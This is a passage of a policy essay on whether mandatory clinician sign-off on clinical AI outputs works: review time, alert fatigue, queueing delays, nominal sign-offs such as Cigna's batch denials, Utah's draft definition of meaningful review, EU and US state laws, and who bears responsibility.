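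The extra reading presumably comes from the review, since the physician now has to read a draft as well as the patient's question. But the review may not have been thorough. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors sent many faulty drafts unchanged.

*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of the changes physicians made to AI drafts. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the most time each, but physicians edited scheduling details so often that those edits took the most time overall. The mandatory validation rule does not require a physician to approve an appointment time, so a clinic could give scheduling edits to its office staff and free physicians' time for the messages that might hurt someone.

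AI-written visit notes have done slightly better. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to a comparison group or to one of two commercial products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. One product reduced time spent on notes by about 10% relative to the comparison group, and the other did not change it significantly. Physicians used the products in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

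*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) gives a good idea of the work involved in carefully reviewing such a note. Two clinicians compared each AI-written note with the consultation transcript, sentence by sentence in both directions, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

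| | Total for 450 notes | Average per note |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentences in the note** | 12,999 | 29 |
| **Sentences in the transcript** | 49,590 | 110 |
| **Note sentences with major fabrications or distortions** | 84 | 0.19 |
| **Major omissions** | 286 | 0.64 |

At three seconds a sentence, a doctor could read the average note in about a minute and a half. Reading the transcript would take another five and a half minutes, but it is the only way to find what the note left out. Omissions made up more than three-quarters of the major errors, so a doctor who reads only the note misses the more useful part of the review.

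The counts combine 18 versions of the system, some of which worked badly, so a current product should make fewer errors. A doctor can also check the note from memory, which is much faster than reading a transcript, but this works best straight after seeing the patient. By the end of a clinic with 20 patients, the doctor may not remember which of them mentioned a rash.

### Echocardiogram reports

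The most favourable recent result comes from AI ECHO INSIGHT, a randomised trial of AI-drafted echocardiogram reports that researchers presented in November 2026. Kaiser Permanente's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* describes a plan for 1,200 past scans in three groups. An AI system, a sonographer (the technician who performs the scan) or a cardiologist drafted each report, and another cardiologist finalised it without knowing which of them had drafted it. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that the reviewing cardiologists couldn't tell the AI drafts from the human ones.

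Whether reading time halved depends on the comparison. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*, gives three average times:

| What the cardiologist did | Time per report |
|---|---|
| **Produced the report without AI** | 8.5 minutes |
| **Reviewed a sonographer's draft** | 282 seconds (4.7 minutes) |
| **Reviewed an AI draft** | 274 seconds (4.6 minutes) |

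Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who did not take part in the trial, told Medical News Today that many cardiologists already start from a sonographer's draft. For those cardiologists, the AI saved eight seconds. It might also save the time sonographers spend drafting, but the cardiologists' reading times don't include that. Kaiser Permanente set out to reduce the hours spent on both jobs.

Cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human ones. A change to any one of 15 parameters counted as substantial, so rates this high are possible with under five minutes' work. If the parameters were independent, a 4.6% chance of changing each would produce the AI figure. An earlier trial covered a single measurement, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Cardiologists in that trial substantially changed 16.8% of AI readings and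 27.2% of sonographers' readings, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI more effective than sonographer interpretation of cardiac function on echocardiograms*.

The review was quick even though half the drafts needed changes, because a cardiologist can correct one valve measurement and keep the rest of the report. In the formula, r × D is small when reviewers can correct an output without redoing it.

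The cardiologist could also see the evidence, because an echocardiogram is a moving picture of the heart and the draft mostly describes what it shows, such as how well the heart pumps or how far a valve opens. A clinician can't check the deterioration score in example B by looking at tonight's blood pressure, or hear the inaudible feature in example C by replaying the recording. The trial therefore shows how long review takes when the reviewer has good evidence, and there is no reason to expect the same speed without it. Even with good evidence, reviewing 60 such reports would take about four and a half hours.

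Tadwalkar also has reservations about quality. The AI was weaker at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and underestimating its severity could delay a patient's valve replacement. The trial also had no independent measure of accuracy. It recorded how often cardiologists changed a draft, and they may have left some errors uncorrected because the draft anchored their judgment.

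Time savings can also vary within a single report. Yesil (2026), in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads*, summarises a review of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging. In a study of brain scans, AI help cut the initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. When the AI drafted the impression, the radiologist's conclusion about what the findings mean, editing took longer. Yesil concludes that corrections use up the time saved, but gives no figure for the extra editing. The reviewers also judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias. Still, a conclusion plausibly takes longer to correct than a description, because the radiologist has to reach their own conclusion before judging the draft.

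### An emergency department where use fell

Doctors can ignore an optional tool that takes up their time. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Even so, doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% of cases to 30% over the trial.

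The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If a doctor opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift, that would drop to about 39% after four hours and about 14% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That may well explain the decline within a shift, though later hours may also have been busier. It doesn't explain the decline over four weeks unless the shifts got longer or harder. A simpler explanation is that the doctors found the tool wasn't worth their time. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors were more willing to use the tool for radiology consultations, so they seem to have been using it where it helped. The published paper, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision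 support system* (2026), is a pilot study in a single department.

Use of AI tools can also rise. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya used a language-model tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. Use rose at nearly every clinic, and by September seven clinics were using the tool in more than 60% of consultations. The work, the staff or the design of the tool may explain why use rose there and fell elsewhere.

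Ignoring SHAKED was fairly safe, because a doctor who didn't open it treated the patient in the usual way. Doctors couldn't do that under a rule that holds an order until they approve it. Such a rule can make a tired doctor open the output at the end of a shift without giving them more time to read it. One emergency clinician interviewed for *Understanding acute vertigo in emergency care in a large London teaching hospital* said of any new tool that "it shouldn't add to our time."

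### A drug alert that doctors could hardly bypass

Medicine had mandatory computer checks long before language models, and one trial tested something close to the validation rule. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to receive or not receive an alert when they ordered one drug for a patient already on the other. The alert was almost as strict as a hard stop, which blocks the order completely.

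The alert worked as intended. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 similar orders in the control group. But the trial ended early because four patients in the alert group had their treatment delayed, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

That is about one delay for every 50 alerts. The trial didn't establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall. But it does show that a strict check can harm patients even when it improves prescribing. The check was also easy, since anyone can see both drugs on the patient's list. If clinicians had needed to judge something they couldn't check, the delays would probably have been longer.

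### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Most hospitals use softer alerts, which a clinician can override with a click, going ahead with the order despite the warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

In *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians overrode 73% of alerts. The researchers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate. The rest were mistakes, and a clinician who dismisses alerts all day may struggle to spot them.

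The number of alerts seems to matter in itself. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a visit. This loss of attention is usually called alert fatigue.

Mandatory validation requires clinicians to approve an output, while a drug alert warns them of a possible problem. But clinicians learn a similar habit from both, because they have to click through to get on with their work.

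If a hospital uses software to pick out the outputs that need careful review, the software may flag most of them and save little time. In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, screening rules for problems such as missing mentions of self-harm or unsupported clinical terms flagged 127 of 139 AI-written counselling summaries (91.4%). The rules were deliberately cautious, and nobody confirmed that the flags marked real errors. At that rate, the filter would spare the doctor with 60 outputs a day about five reviews, saving 15 minutes of the three hours.

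In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) recommend that hospitals reserve mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions and use less intrusive cues elsewhere. They also recommend monitoring how often clinicians override or bypass the safeguards and how burdensome they find them. That seems right, but it only helps if the high-risk list stays short. Hospitals find it easier to add items to such a list than to remove them, because nobody wants to be responsible for removing a check that would have saved a patient.

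### Double checks by nurses

Nurses have years of experience with a similar rule. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-alert medicines, which can do serious harm if given wrongly. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows that answer.

For *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and compared what they saw with the patients' records.

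| | Double check mandatory (3,563 doses) | Double check optional (1,577 doses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurses did a double check** | 93.5% | 26.3% |
| **Odds of an error with a double check, relative to none** | 0.89 (not significant) | 0.71 (significant) |

Nurses mostly did the double checks that were mandatory for some doses, but only 36 of these checks, or 1% of the doses that required one, were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, so the mandatory ones took about 355 hours in total. They had no clear effect on errors.

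Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, perhaps because nurses asked for a second opinion when something worried them. This bears on premise 6, that too many outputs would go unreviewed if clinicians could choose. Nurses skipped about three in four optional checks, as a supporter of mandatory review would fear, but the checks they made may have been more useful. The study was observational, so the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways. The comparison for mandatory checks was also rather weak because nurses skipped so few of them.

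Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* and found too little evidence to conclude that double checking is more effective than single checking. Only three of the studies explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

A clinician who approves an AI output has normally seen the AI's answer first, which can influence their judgment. For an independent check, the clinician would have to work out an answer before seeing the AI's. For a drug dose, that takes a calculation. For an output that can't be checked, it takes about as long as doing the task. When Schlicker and colleagues had people classify heart sounds before seeing the AI's label, this didn't help them catch more errors.

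### Waiting for a reviewer

The time a review takes is only part of the delay. An output also has to wait until the reviewer is free, and the wait grows sharply as the reviewer gets busier. Let m be the average length of a review and u the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. In a standard queueing model, with one reviewer, outputs that arrive at random and reviews of widely varying length,

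average wait = m × u / (1 − u).

With reviews that average three minutes, the waits are:

| Reviewer's time taken up by reviews | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 75% | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |

Fast review needs spare capacity, so a hospital has to pay for some time in which the reviewer does no reviewing. If a manager tried to improve efficiency by doubling, or nearly doubling, the workload of a reviewer who is idle half the time, outputs would wait at least nine times as long. The reviewer usually has other patients as well, which lengthens the wait further.

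Mandatory review is hardest on small clinics. Covering one reviewer post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people, however few outputs arrive. A large hospital producing 240 outputs a day would pay for six minutes of cover per output, while a rural hospital producing ten would pay for 2.4 hours. The rural hospital would probably add the reviews to the duties of a doctor already on call, who may be asleep or with another patient.

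The Kenyan clinics handled 78,366 consultations, or about 53 per clinic per day. If each consultation produced one output that needed a separate three-minute review, every clinic would need more than two and a half hours of a qualified reviewer's time a day, and a clinic with that much time to spare might need the AI less.

Larger institutions also have more staff to evaluate tools beforehand, which could shorten the list of outputs that need individual approval. The American Heart Association (2025) warned that AI oversight varies most among smaller, rural and non-academic institutions. Pan and colleagues likewise name uneven resources as a limit on their proposals. A uniform rule therefore takes the most time and causes the most delay per patient where clinicians are scarcest. Patients in these places need protection at least as much as others, because a specialist is least likely to be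 there to catch an error, but a signature from an overworked generalist who can't check the output gives them very little protection.

Mandatory review also burdens some hospital staff more than others. If a tool drafts reports in place of a sonographer, the hospital saves the sonographer's hours, but the cardiologist has to review the drafts. A budget that counts only the sonographer's hours will show a saving however long the cardiologist spends on review. Patients lose out too, because the three hours a ward doctor spends approving outputs are taken from other work, most likely time at the bedside.

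### When delay does more harm than the error

For some outputs, waiting for approval is more dangerous than acting on a mistake. Suppose a ward produces 100 high deterioration scores, 30 of them correct, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each before deciding whether to call the emergency team. Suppose also, generously, that the reviewer spots 20 of the 70 false alarms and never dismisses a true one. The hospital avoids 20 unnecessary visits, but 30 deteriorating patients each wait an extra ten minutes for help, which is 15 minutes of delay for each visit avoided. Few hospitals would accept that trade, and it would be much worse if the reviewer wrongly dismissed even one true alarm.

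The earlier formula for the gain from review leaves out the harm from delay, which can simply be subtracted. With the same invented numbers, review by someone who catches 60% of errors yields a gain of 2.025 per output. If the output waits 27 minutes and the review takes three, delay cancels that gain once the average harm per minute reaches 0.0675. If the reviewer catches only 19.5% of errors, the gain is zero even before delay is counted, so any harm from delay makes review a net loss.

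The harm from delay is clearest in heart attacks where a clot completely blocks an artery of the heart, because muscle dies until doctors reopen it. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a tool that detects such heart attacks in real time and was associated with a shorter time from the patient's arrival to the procedure that reopens the artery. A cardiologist can read the ECG while the team prepares for the procedure, but requiring the cardiologist's approval before the team assembles could use up the time the tool saved.

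In Pan and colleagues' framework, time pressure can trigger escalation or a second review, as can severe or irreversible harm. This is understandable, since a rushed decision leaves no chance to correct a mistake. But finding a second reviewer takes time, and this trigger would add that delay when there is the least time to wait.

The harm from waiting for approval depends largely on the care the patient gets in the meantime. If nurses can still call the emergency team on their own judgment, a patient whose score is awaiting approval is no worse off than on a ward without the software. But if the ward has cut back its observation rounds because it relies on the software, nurses check the patient less often and receive no alert until somebody approves it.

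Delay does little harm for other outputs. A patient with a slow-growing cancer can usually wait a day for an oncologist to reconsider an AI-drafted chemotherapy dose, and an overdose could be fatal. An approval step makes most sense for decisions like this one, where acting is much more dangerous than waiting. But the extra day also gives the oncologist time to repeat a kidney test or ask a pharmacist to recalculate the dose, which means the output can be checked after all.

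## When a signature counts as a review

A hospital's records can prove that an oncologist approved a chemotherapy dose, but usually not that the oncologist recalculated it, because the same entry appears if the oncologist just clicked "approve" between two patients.

A review is meaningful if someone with the time, information and authority to reject the output evaluates it for the specific patient before it takes effect. It is nominal if the reviewer signs off without an evaluation that could have led to a rejection. On a ward where only consultants may overrule the software, a junior doctor's reviews are nominal even if the doctor reads every recommendation closely.

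Some reviews are neither nominal nor meaningful. Suppose a cardiologist receives the heart-sound label in example C, examines the patient for ten minutes, finds no evidence for or against the label, and approves it. The review wasn't nominal, because the examination could have turned up a reason to reject the label. But it wasn't meaningful either, because the cardiologist had too little information to judge the label. Conscientious reviews of unverifiable outputs are probably often like this.

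### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known case of apparently nominal review comes from health insurance. *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (ProPublica, 2023), describes a system that the US insurer Cigna used to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures it covered for that diagnosis. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

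The doctors may have read some of the claims, since 1.2 seconds is only an average. But a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If most denials went that fast, the average allows a five-minute review of only about one claim in 300.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, matched codes without using AI, and denied nobody care because the reviews took place after treatment. The last point is fair, though a patient could still be left with the bill. The point about matching codes helps Cigna less, because if a decision only requires comparing two codes, a program can make it and the doctor's signature adds no medical judgment. For a decision that depends on the patient's circumstances, 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open the file.

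Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denied it on medical grounds. Cigna had the signatures, so a regulator who looked only for them would have found nothing wrong.

### Utah's draft definition

Utah may write the difference between meaningful and nominal review into law. On November 24, 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone". The state's slides for a public meeting list the line between autonomous and assistive AI as a gap in current regulation, and the draft is an attempt to draw that line.

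Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the main provisions. A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the output for that particular patient before the patient receives it, and is free to change or refuse it. Five arrangements do not count. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Arrangement that does not count | Example | What it can miss |
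|---|---|---|
| Checking a sample of outputs | A pharmacist reads one drafted reply in ten | Errors in the other nine |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A doctor reads the methotrexate reply the next morning | The tablet the patient took overnight |
| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | A clerk confirms that every patient has a deterioration score | A score based on the wrong patient's blood results |
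| Letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it | An order takes effect after ten minutes if nobody objects | Orders that nobody opened |
| Review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A ward doctor has 20 minutes for 60 outputs | Any error that takes more than 20 seconds to find |

The draft also sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system may draft a note or suggest a diagnosis, but it takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before any provider has looked at the action. An integrated autonomous system can prescribe, treat or diagnose "without meaningful review". Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which includes regular audits. Utah's pilot of AI prescription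 renewals runs under such an agreement. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the pilot's plan to move to random checks of about 10% of prescriptions. Because of the agreement, those checks would not have to count as meaningful review.

The classification of Example B depends on the definition of a clinical action. If a high deterioration score pages the emergency team automatically, and a page is a clinical action, the software is a directive system and needs an agreement with the state. The hospital could avoid this by having a nurse approve every page, but patients would then wait longer for help. Letting the team set out at once and a nurse call it back would fall under the exclusion for outputs that go ahead unless someone stops them. It seems more sensible to treat the page as a request for a clinician's attention, since the team still decides on treatment when it arrives.

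The exclusion for overloaded reviewers concerns the reviewer's circumstances, so it may apply even to outputs that were read properly. If the doctor with 60 outputs reads six of them properly and clicks through the rest, perhaps not even the six count as reviewed. A hospital could avoid the problem by limiting each reviewer's queue to what fits in the available time, but somebody would still have to review the other 54. Nonalgorithmic asks who will do all this reviewing for an entire health system.

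### Too little information to judge

Outputs that nobody can check are harder to handle because the reviewer, by definition, has too little information. If the draft's last exclusion is taken literally, a sign-off on such an output may never count as meaningful review, however long the reviewer spends on it.

Whether a signature counts as a review affects how the state would classify the software. In example C, the software labels a heart sound and a cardiologist approves the label before anyone acts on it. The approval is an "affirmative decision", so the software looks assistive. But if the cardiologist can't judge the label, the software is in effect diagnosing "without meaningful review", so it also looks autonomous. A hospital could use the software freely if it were classified as assistive, but would need an agreement with the state if it were classified as autonomous.

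There is a good case for treating the software as autonomous, because a signature from someone who can't judge the label gives the patient little protection. The state therefore has more reason to supervise the tool itself. US device law similarly keeps software under FDA oversight if clinicians can't independently review the basis of its recommendations. But many tools now used with a clinician's approval could then end up in a programme meant for temporary experiments.

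On a looser reading, the reviewer needs enough information to judge whether acting on the output is reasonable, not whether the output is right. A nurse who knows a deterioration score's track record, sees that the potassium result is missing and has just examined the patient could meet that standard. This reading is closer to what validation means in the mandatory validation rule, and is probably the only one under which the rule and the draft are compatible.

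The looser reading is easy to abuse, though. A hospital could give every reviewer a leaflet about the software's average accuracy and declare them informed. One safeguard would be to list in advance the findings that should lead a reviewer to reject an output. For the deterioration score, these might include a missing blood result, a pulse taken just after the patient climbed the stairs, or a pregnancy if the developer never tested the software on pregnant patients. For the heart-sound label, the list might contain little beyond a poor recording. If nobody can name a finding that would justify rejecting an output, a review of it will be a formality, however long it takes.

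### What existing laws require

Utah's definition would be unusually detailed. State legislatures considered more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). The main duties already in law have quite different triggers.

| Law | What triggers review | Who must do it | What counts as compliance |
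|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** (for most AI medical devices, from August 2, 2028) | Use of a high-risk AI system | People with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The hospital assigns these people, follows the maker's instructions and monitors the system |
| **California SB 1120** (since January 2025) | A health insurer's decision on whether care is medically necessary | A licensed physician or other qualified licensed professional | The professional evaluates the clinical issues and makes the decision |
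| **California AB 3030** (since January 2025) | An AI-written message to a patient about clinical information | A licensed or certified provider, if the clinic chooses review | The provider reads and reviews the message, or the clinic labels it as AI-written and explains how to reach a human |
| **Texas SB 1188** (since September 2025) | A practitioner's use of AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner | The practitioner reviews all records made with AI, to the state medical board's standards, and tells patients about the AI |
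| **Illinois HB 1806** (since August 2025) | Use of AI to support therapy | The licensed therapist | The therapist reviews the AI's work and approves any treatment plan. AI may not make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist |

None of these triggers depends on whether anyone can check the output.

The EU's duty doesn't require anyone to approve each output, although it sounds the most like mandatory validation. Article 14, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, mostly concerns design. The maker has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation and stop the system. Awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias, since the AI-trained physicians in the trial in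 Pakistan still did worse with flawed suggestions.

Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign suitable people to oversee the system, but they may organise the work themselves. The "necessary support" these people must receive could include enough time for oversight, although the article sets no minimum. A hospital could apparently comply by having a trained cardiologist monitor the heart-sound software and intervene when something looks wrong, even if the cardiologist doesn't see every label.

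The EU requires human review of individual results for one type of AI. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The system's logs must also record who checked the result. Neither requirement applies to medical AI, so a hospital's logs could meet the legal minimum without naming a reviewer.

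The EU duties for medical AI have also been postponed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both give August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. Most AI medical devices fall into this group because an outside body has to assess them before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Emergency triage systems are also on a separate list of high-risk uses, to which the rules apply from December 2, 2027. The extra time may be useful to hospitals. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the law.

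The duties could still shrink before 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows the European Commission to limit requirements where device law already sets an equivalent standard. A separate proposal to revise device law would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. In September 2026 TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The EU has already made a similar change for machinery, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes.

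According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, California's insurance law SB 1120 allows only licensed professionals to determine medical necessity. In each case, they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Signing a batch of unread denials would therefore break the law, but a regulator would still need the insurer's timestamps or internal documents to prove it. New York has stricter qualifications for reviewers. According to the *State AI health tracker*, a reviewer who denies care may have to share the profession and specialty of the patient's own provider. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that more states passed laws in 2026 requiring human oversight of denials.

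Under AB 3030, California's rule on patient messages, the clinic in example A may send the methotrexate draft without review if it tells the patient that AI wrote the message and how to reach a person. If a provider reads and reviews the draft first, the clinic can leave that notice out. A nominal review could therefore leave the patient worse off than no review, because the patient would receive the same wrong dose without the notice that might have prompted a call to the clinic.

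The Texas duty covers records, so it applies well to AI-written visit notes. But reading a note doesn't reveal what the software left out, so a medical board that wanted the review to catch omissions would have to specify what doctors should compare the note with.

Illinois bans AI therapy and requires human review of other AI uses. The ban makes sense because a therapist could hardly approve each sentence of a live conversation before the client heard it. According to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, therapists in Illinois may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, transcribing or summarising, but only under human review and with the client's written consent. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada limits providers to administrative uses, requires independent review of any AI output, and sets fines of up to $15,000.

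### How a hospital could detect nominal review

Five kinds of evidence can help a hospital tell meaningful reviews from nominal ones, and each can mislead.

Time per output is the easiest measure to collect. It works best as a lower limit, since nobody can read a 29-sentence visit note in ten seconds. But a pharmacist can compare a methotrexate draft with the prescription almost that fast, so a quick approval can be a good one. A slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted. If a hospital disciplines staff for fast approvals, some will leave the window open while they do something else.

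Recording what the reviewer opened would usually be more informative than recording only a signature. A pharmacist who approved a draft without opening the prescription probably didn't check the draft, unless they had just seen the prescription elsewhere. This works less well for outputs that nobody can check, because no particular document would show whether the output was correct.

Override rates are also easy to collect. If e is again the share of outputs that are wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share s of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, then

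override rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer's override rate is 7.75%. Someone who rejected 7.75% of outputs at random would have the same rate but catch only about 7.75% of the wrong ones. A target for overrides would make the rate an even worse measure of review, because reviewers could meet it by changing harmless details.

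A long run without any overrides is more revealing, but only if errors are fairly common. The reviewer in this example would have about one chance in ten million of approving 200 outputs in a row. If only one output in 1,000 were wrong, and the reviewer still caught 60% of errors but rejected only one correct output in 1,000, the chance of 200 approvals in a row would be about 73%. A hospital with an accurate tool therefore can't infer much from a reviewer who always agrees with it.

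A hospital can measure s directly by planting errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. The software has to intercept any planted error that the reviewer approves before it reaches a patient. The hospital also has to count rejections of correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Measuring a reviewer's detection rate with planted errors takes time. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Planting more errors narrows that range but also makes errors more common, and reviewers who expect a test may pay more attention than usual. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because a wrong dose is simple to insert, whereas a subtle omission from a 600-page record takes a lot of work to design.

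For example C, the hospital could use old recordings from patients whose echocardiograms later showed whether the heart was diseased, and reverse some of the labels. If reviewers reject the false labels no more often than the true ones, their approval isn't protecting anyone from wrong labels. This wouldn't show that the reviewers were careless, because a cardiologist who spends ten minutes on each label could get the same score as one who clicks straight through. If a cardiologist is trying hard but has no basis for judging the label, more training or discipline won't help.

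Judging reviewers by later outcomes avoids the artificiality of planted errors. Some outputs that nobody can check before a decision can be checked afterwards. A hospital could send randomly chosen patients for an echocardiogram the week after the decision to see whether the reviewer was right to accept or reject the label. But if 5% of labels are wrong, 100 scans would reveal only about five wrong labels, too few to judge a reviewer.

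Outcomes are harder to interpret when the decision changes them. If a surgeon rejects a recommendation to operate, nobody finds out how that patient would have done after surgery. Treatment can also hide whether a deterioration score was right. Testing a five-year cancer forecast takes five years, so the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be much too short, although the law does require a period appropriate to the system's purpose.

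Hospitals may seldom collect this evidence. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live is too strong, because a study can leave out oversight that existed, and 12 studies are a small sample. The doctors may also have reviewed individual outputs every day. But unless a hospital kept checking those reviews, it could not reliably notice if they became a formality.

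## Who is responsible after the sign-off

A sign-off attaches a name to a decision, even if nobody can show that the person reviewed anything. Some people support mandatory validation mainly for that reason. They want a doctor to approve a high-risk output even if the doctor has little chance of catching an error, because they think somebody should have to answer to the patient.

Being responsible for an output can mean deserving blame, having broken a professional duty, or owing damages. Each depends on different facts about the person who signed off on it.

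| | What the signer must have known | What the signer must have been able to do | If a draft approved unread happens to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral responsibility** | That there was a risk, or enough to suspect one | Choose differently | The signer still deserves some blame |
| **Professional duty** | What the tool is for and where it fails | Review the output, refuse it or ask for help | The signer still broke the duty |
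| **Legal liability for malpractice** | What a reasonable clinician would have known | Prevent the harm by taking reasonable care | No claim, because the patient came to no harm |

If the cardiologist in example C approves a heart-sound label that turns out to be wrong, they can fairly bear all three kinds of responsibility for relying on the software, but not for the error in the label, which more care wouldn't have revealed. Whether relying on the software was reasonable depends on its track record, which the hospital may never have shown the cardiologist.

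Some professional guidance seems to expect more. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license US doctors. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, told Law360 that the federation's AI principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Ehrenfeld opposes the principles, but Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by how much they emphasised physicians. Cohen thinks hospitals should bear some of the liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. A speaker on a panel covered by Medical Economics called physicians who use AI "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and added that they must know exactly what the tools can and can't do, a condition few cardiologists could meet in example C.

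Holding people accountable might also protect patients by making reviewers more careful, but only where care makes a difference. A pharmacist who fears a lawsuit over the methotrexate reply has good reason to open the prescription. But if the software reports a feature nobody can hear, listening harder won't help a cardiologist who fears a lawsuit, and she may order unnecessary scans instead. The developer can retrain the software, and the hospital can test it or switch it off, so the threat of liability would probably do more good if it fell on them. Ehrenfeld likewise would place responsibility on whoever can best reduce the harm.

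### Owning the treatment decision

Parsons and Rodman's commentary, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, defends the doctor's accountability on grounds that don't depend on catching errors. As UVA Research News summarises it, a diagnosis doesn't settle what to do next, however accurate AI becomes. Someone has to choose which risks this patient should take, and there is no "correct" answer for the software to find. If a doctor departs from the textbook answer, "someone must answer for that deviation". In Parsons and Rodman's view, AI can't do so because it has no stake in the outcome.

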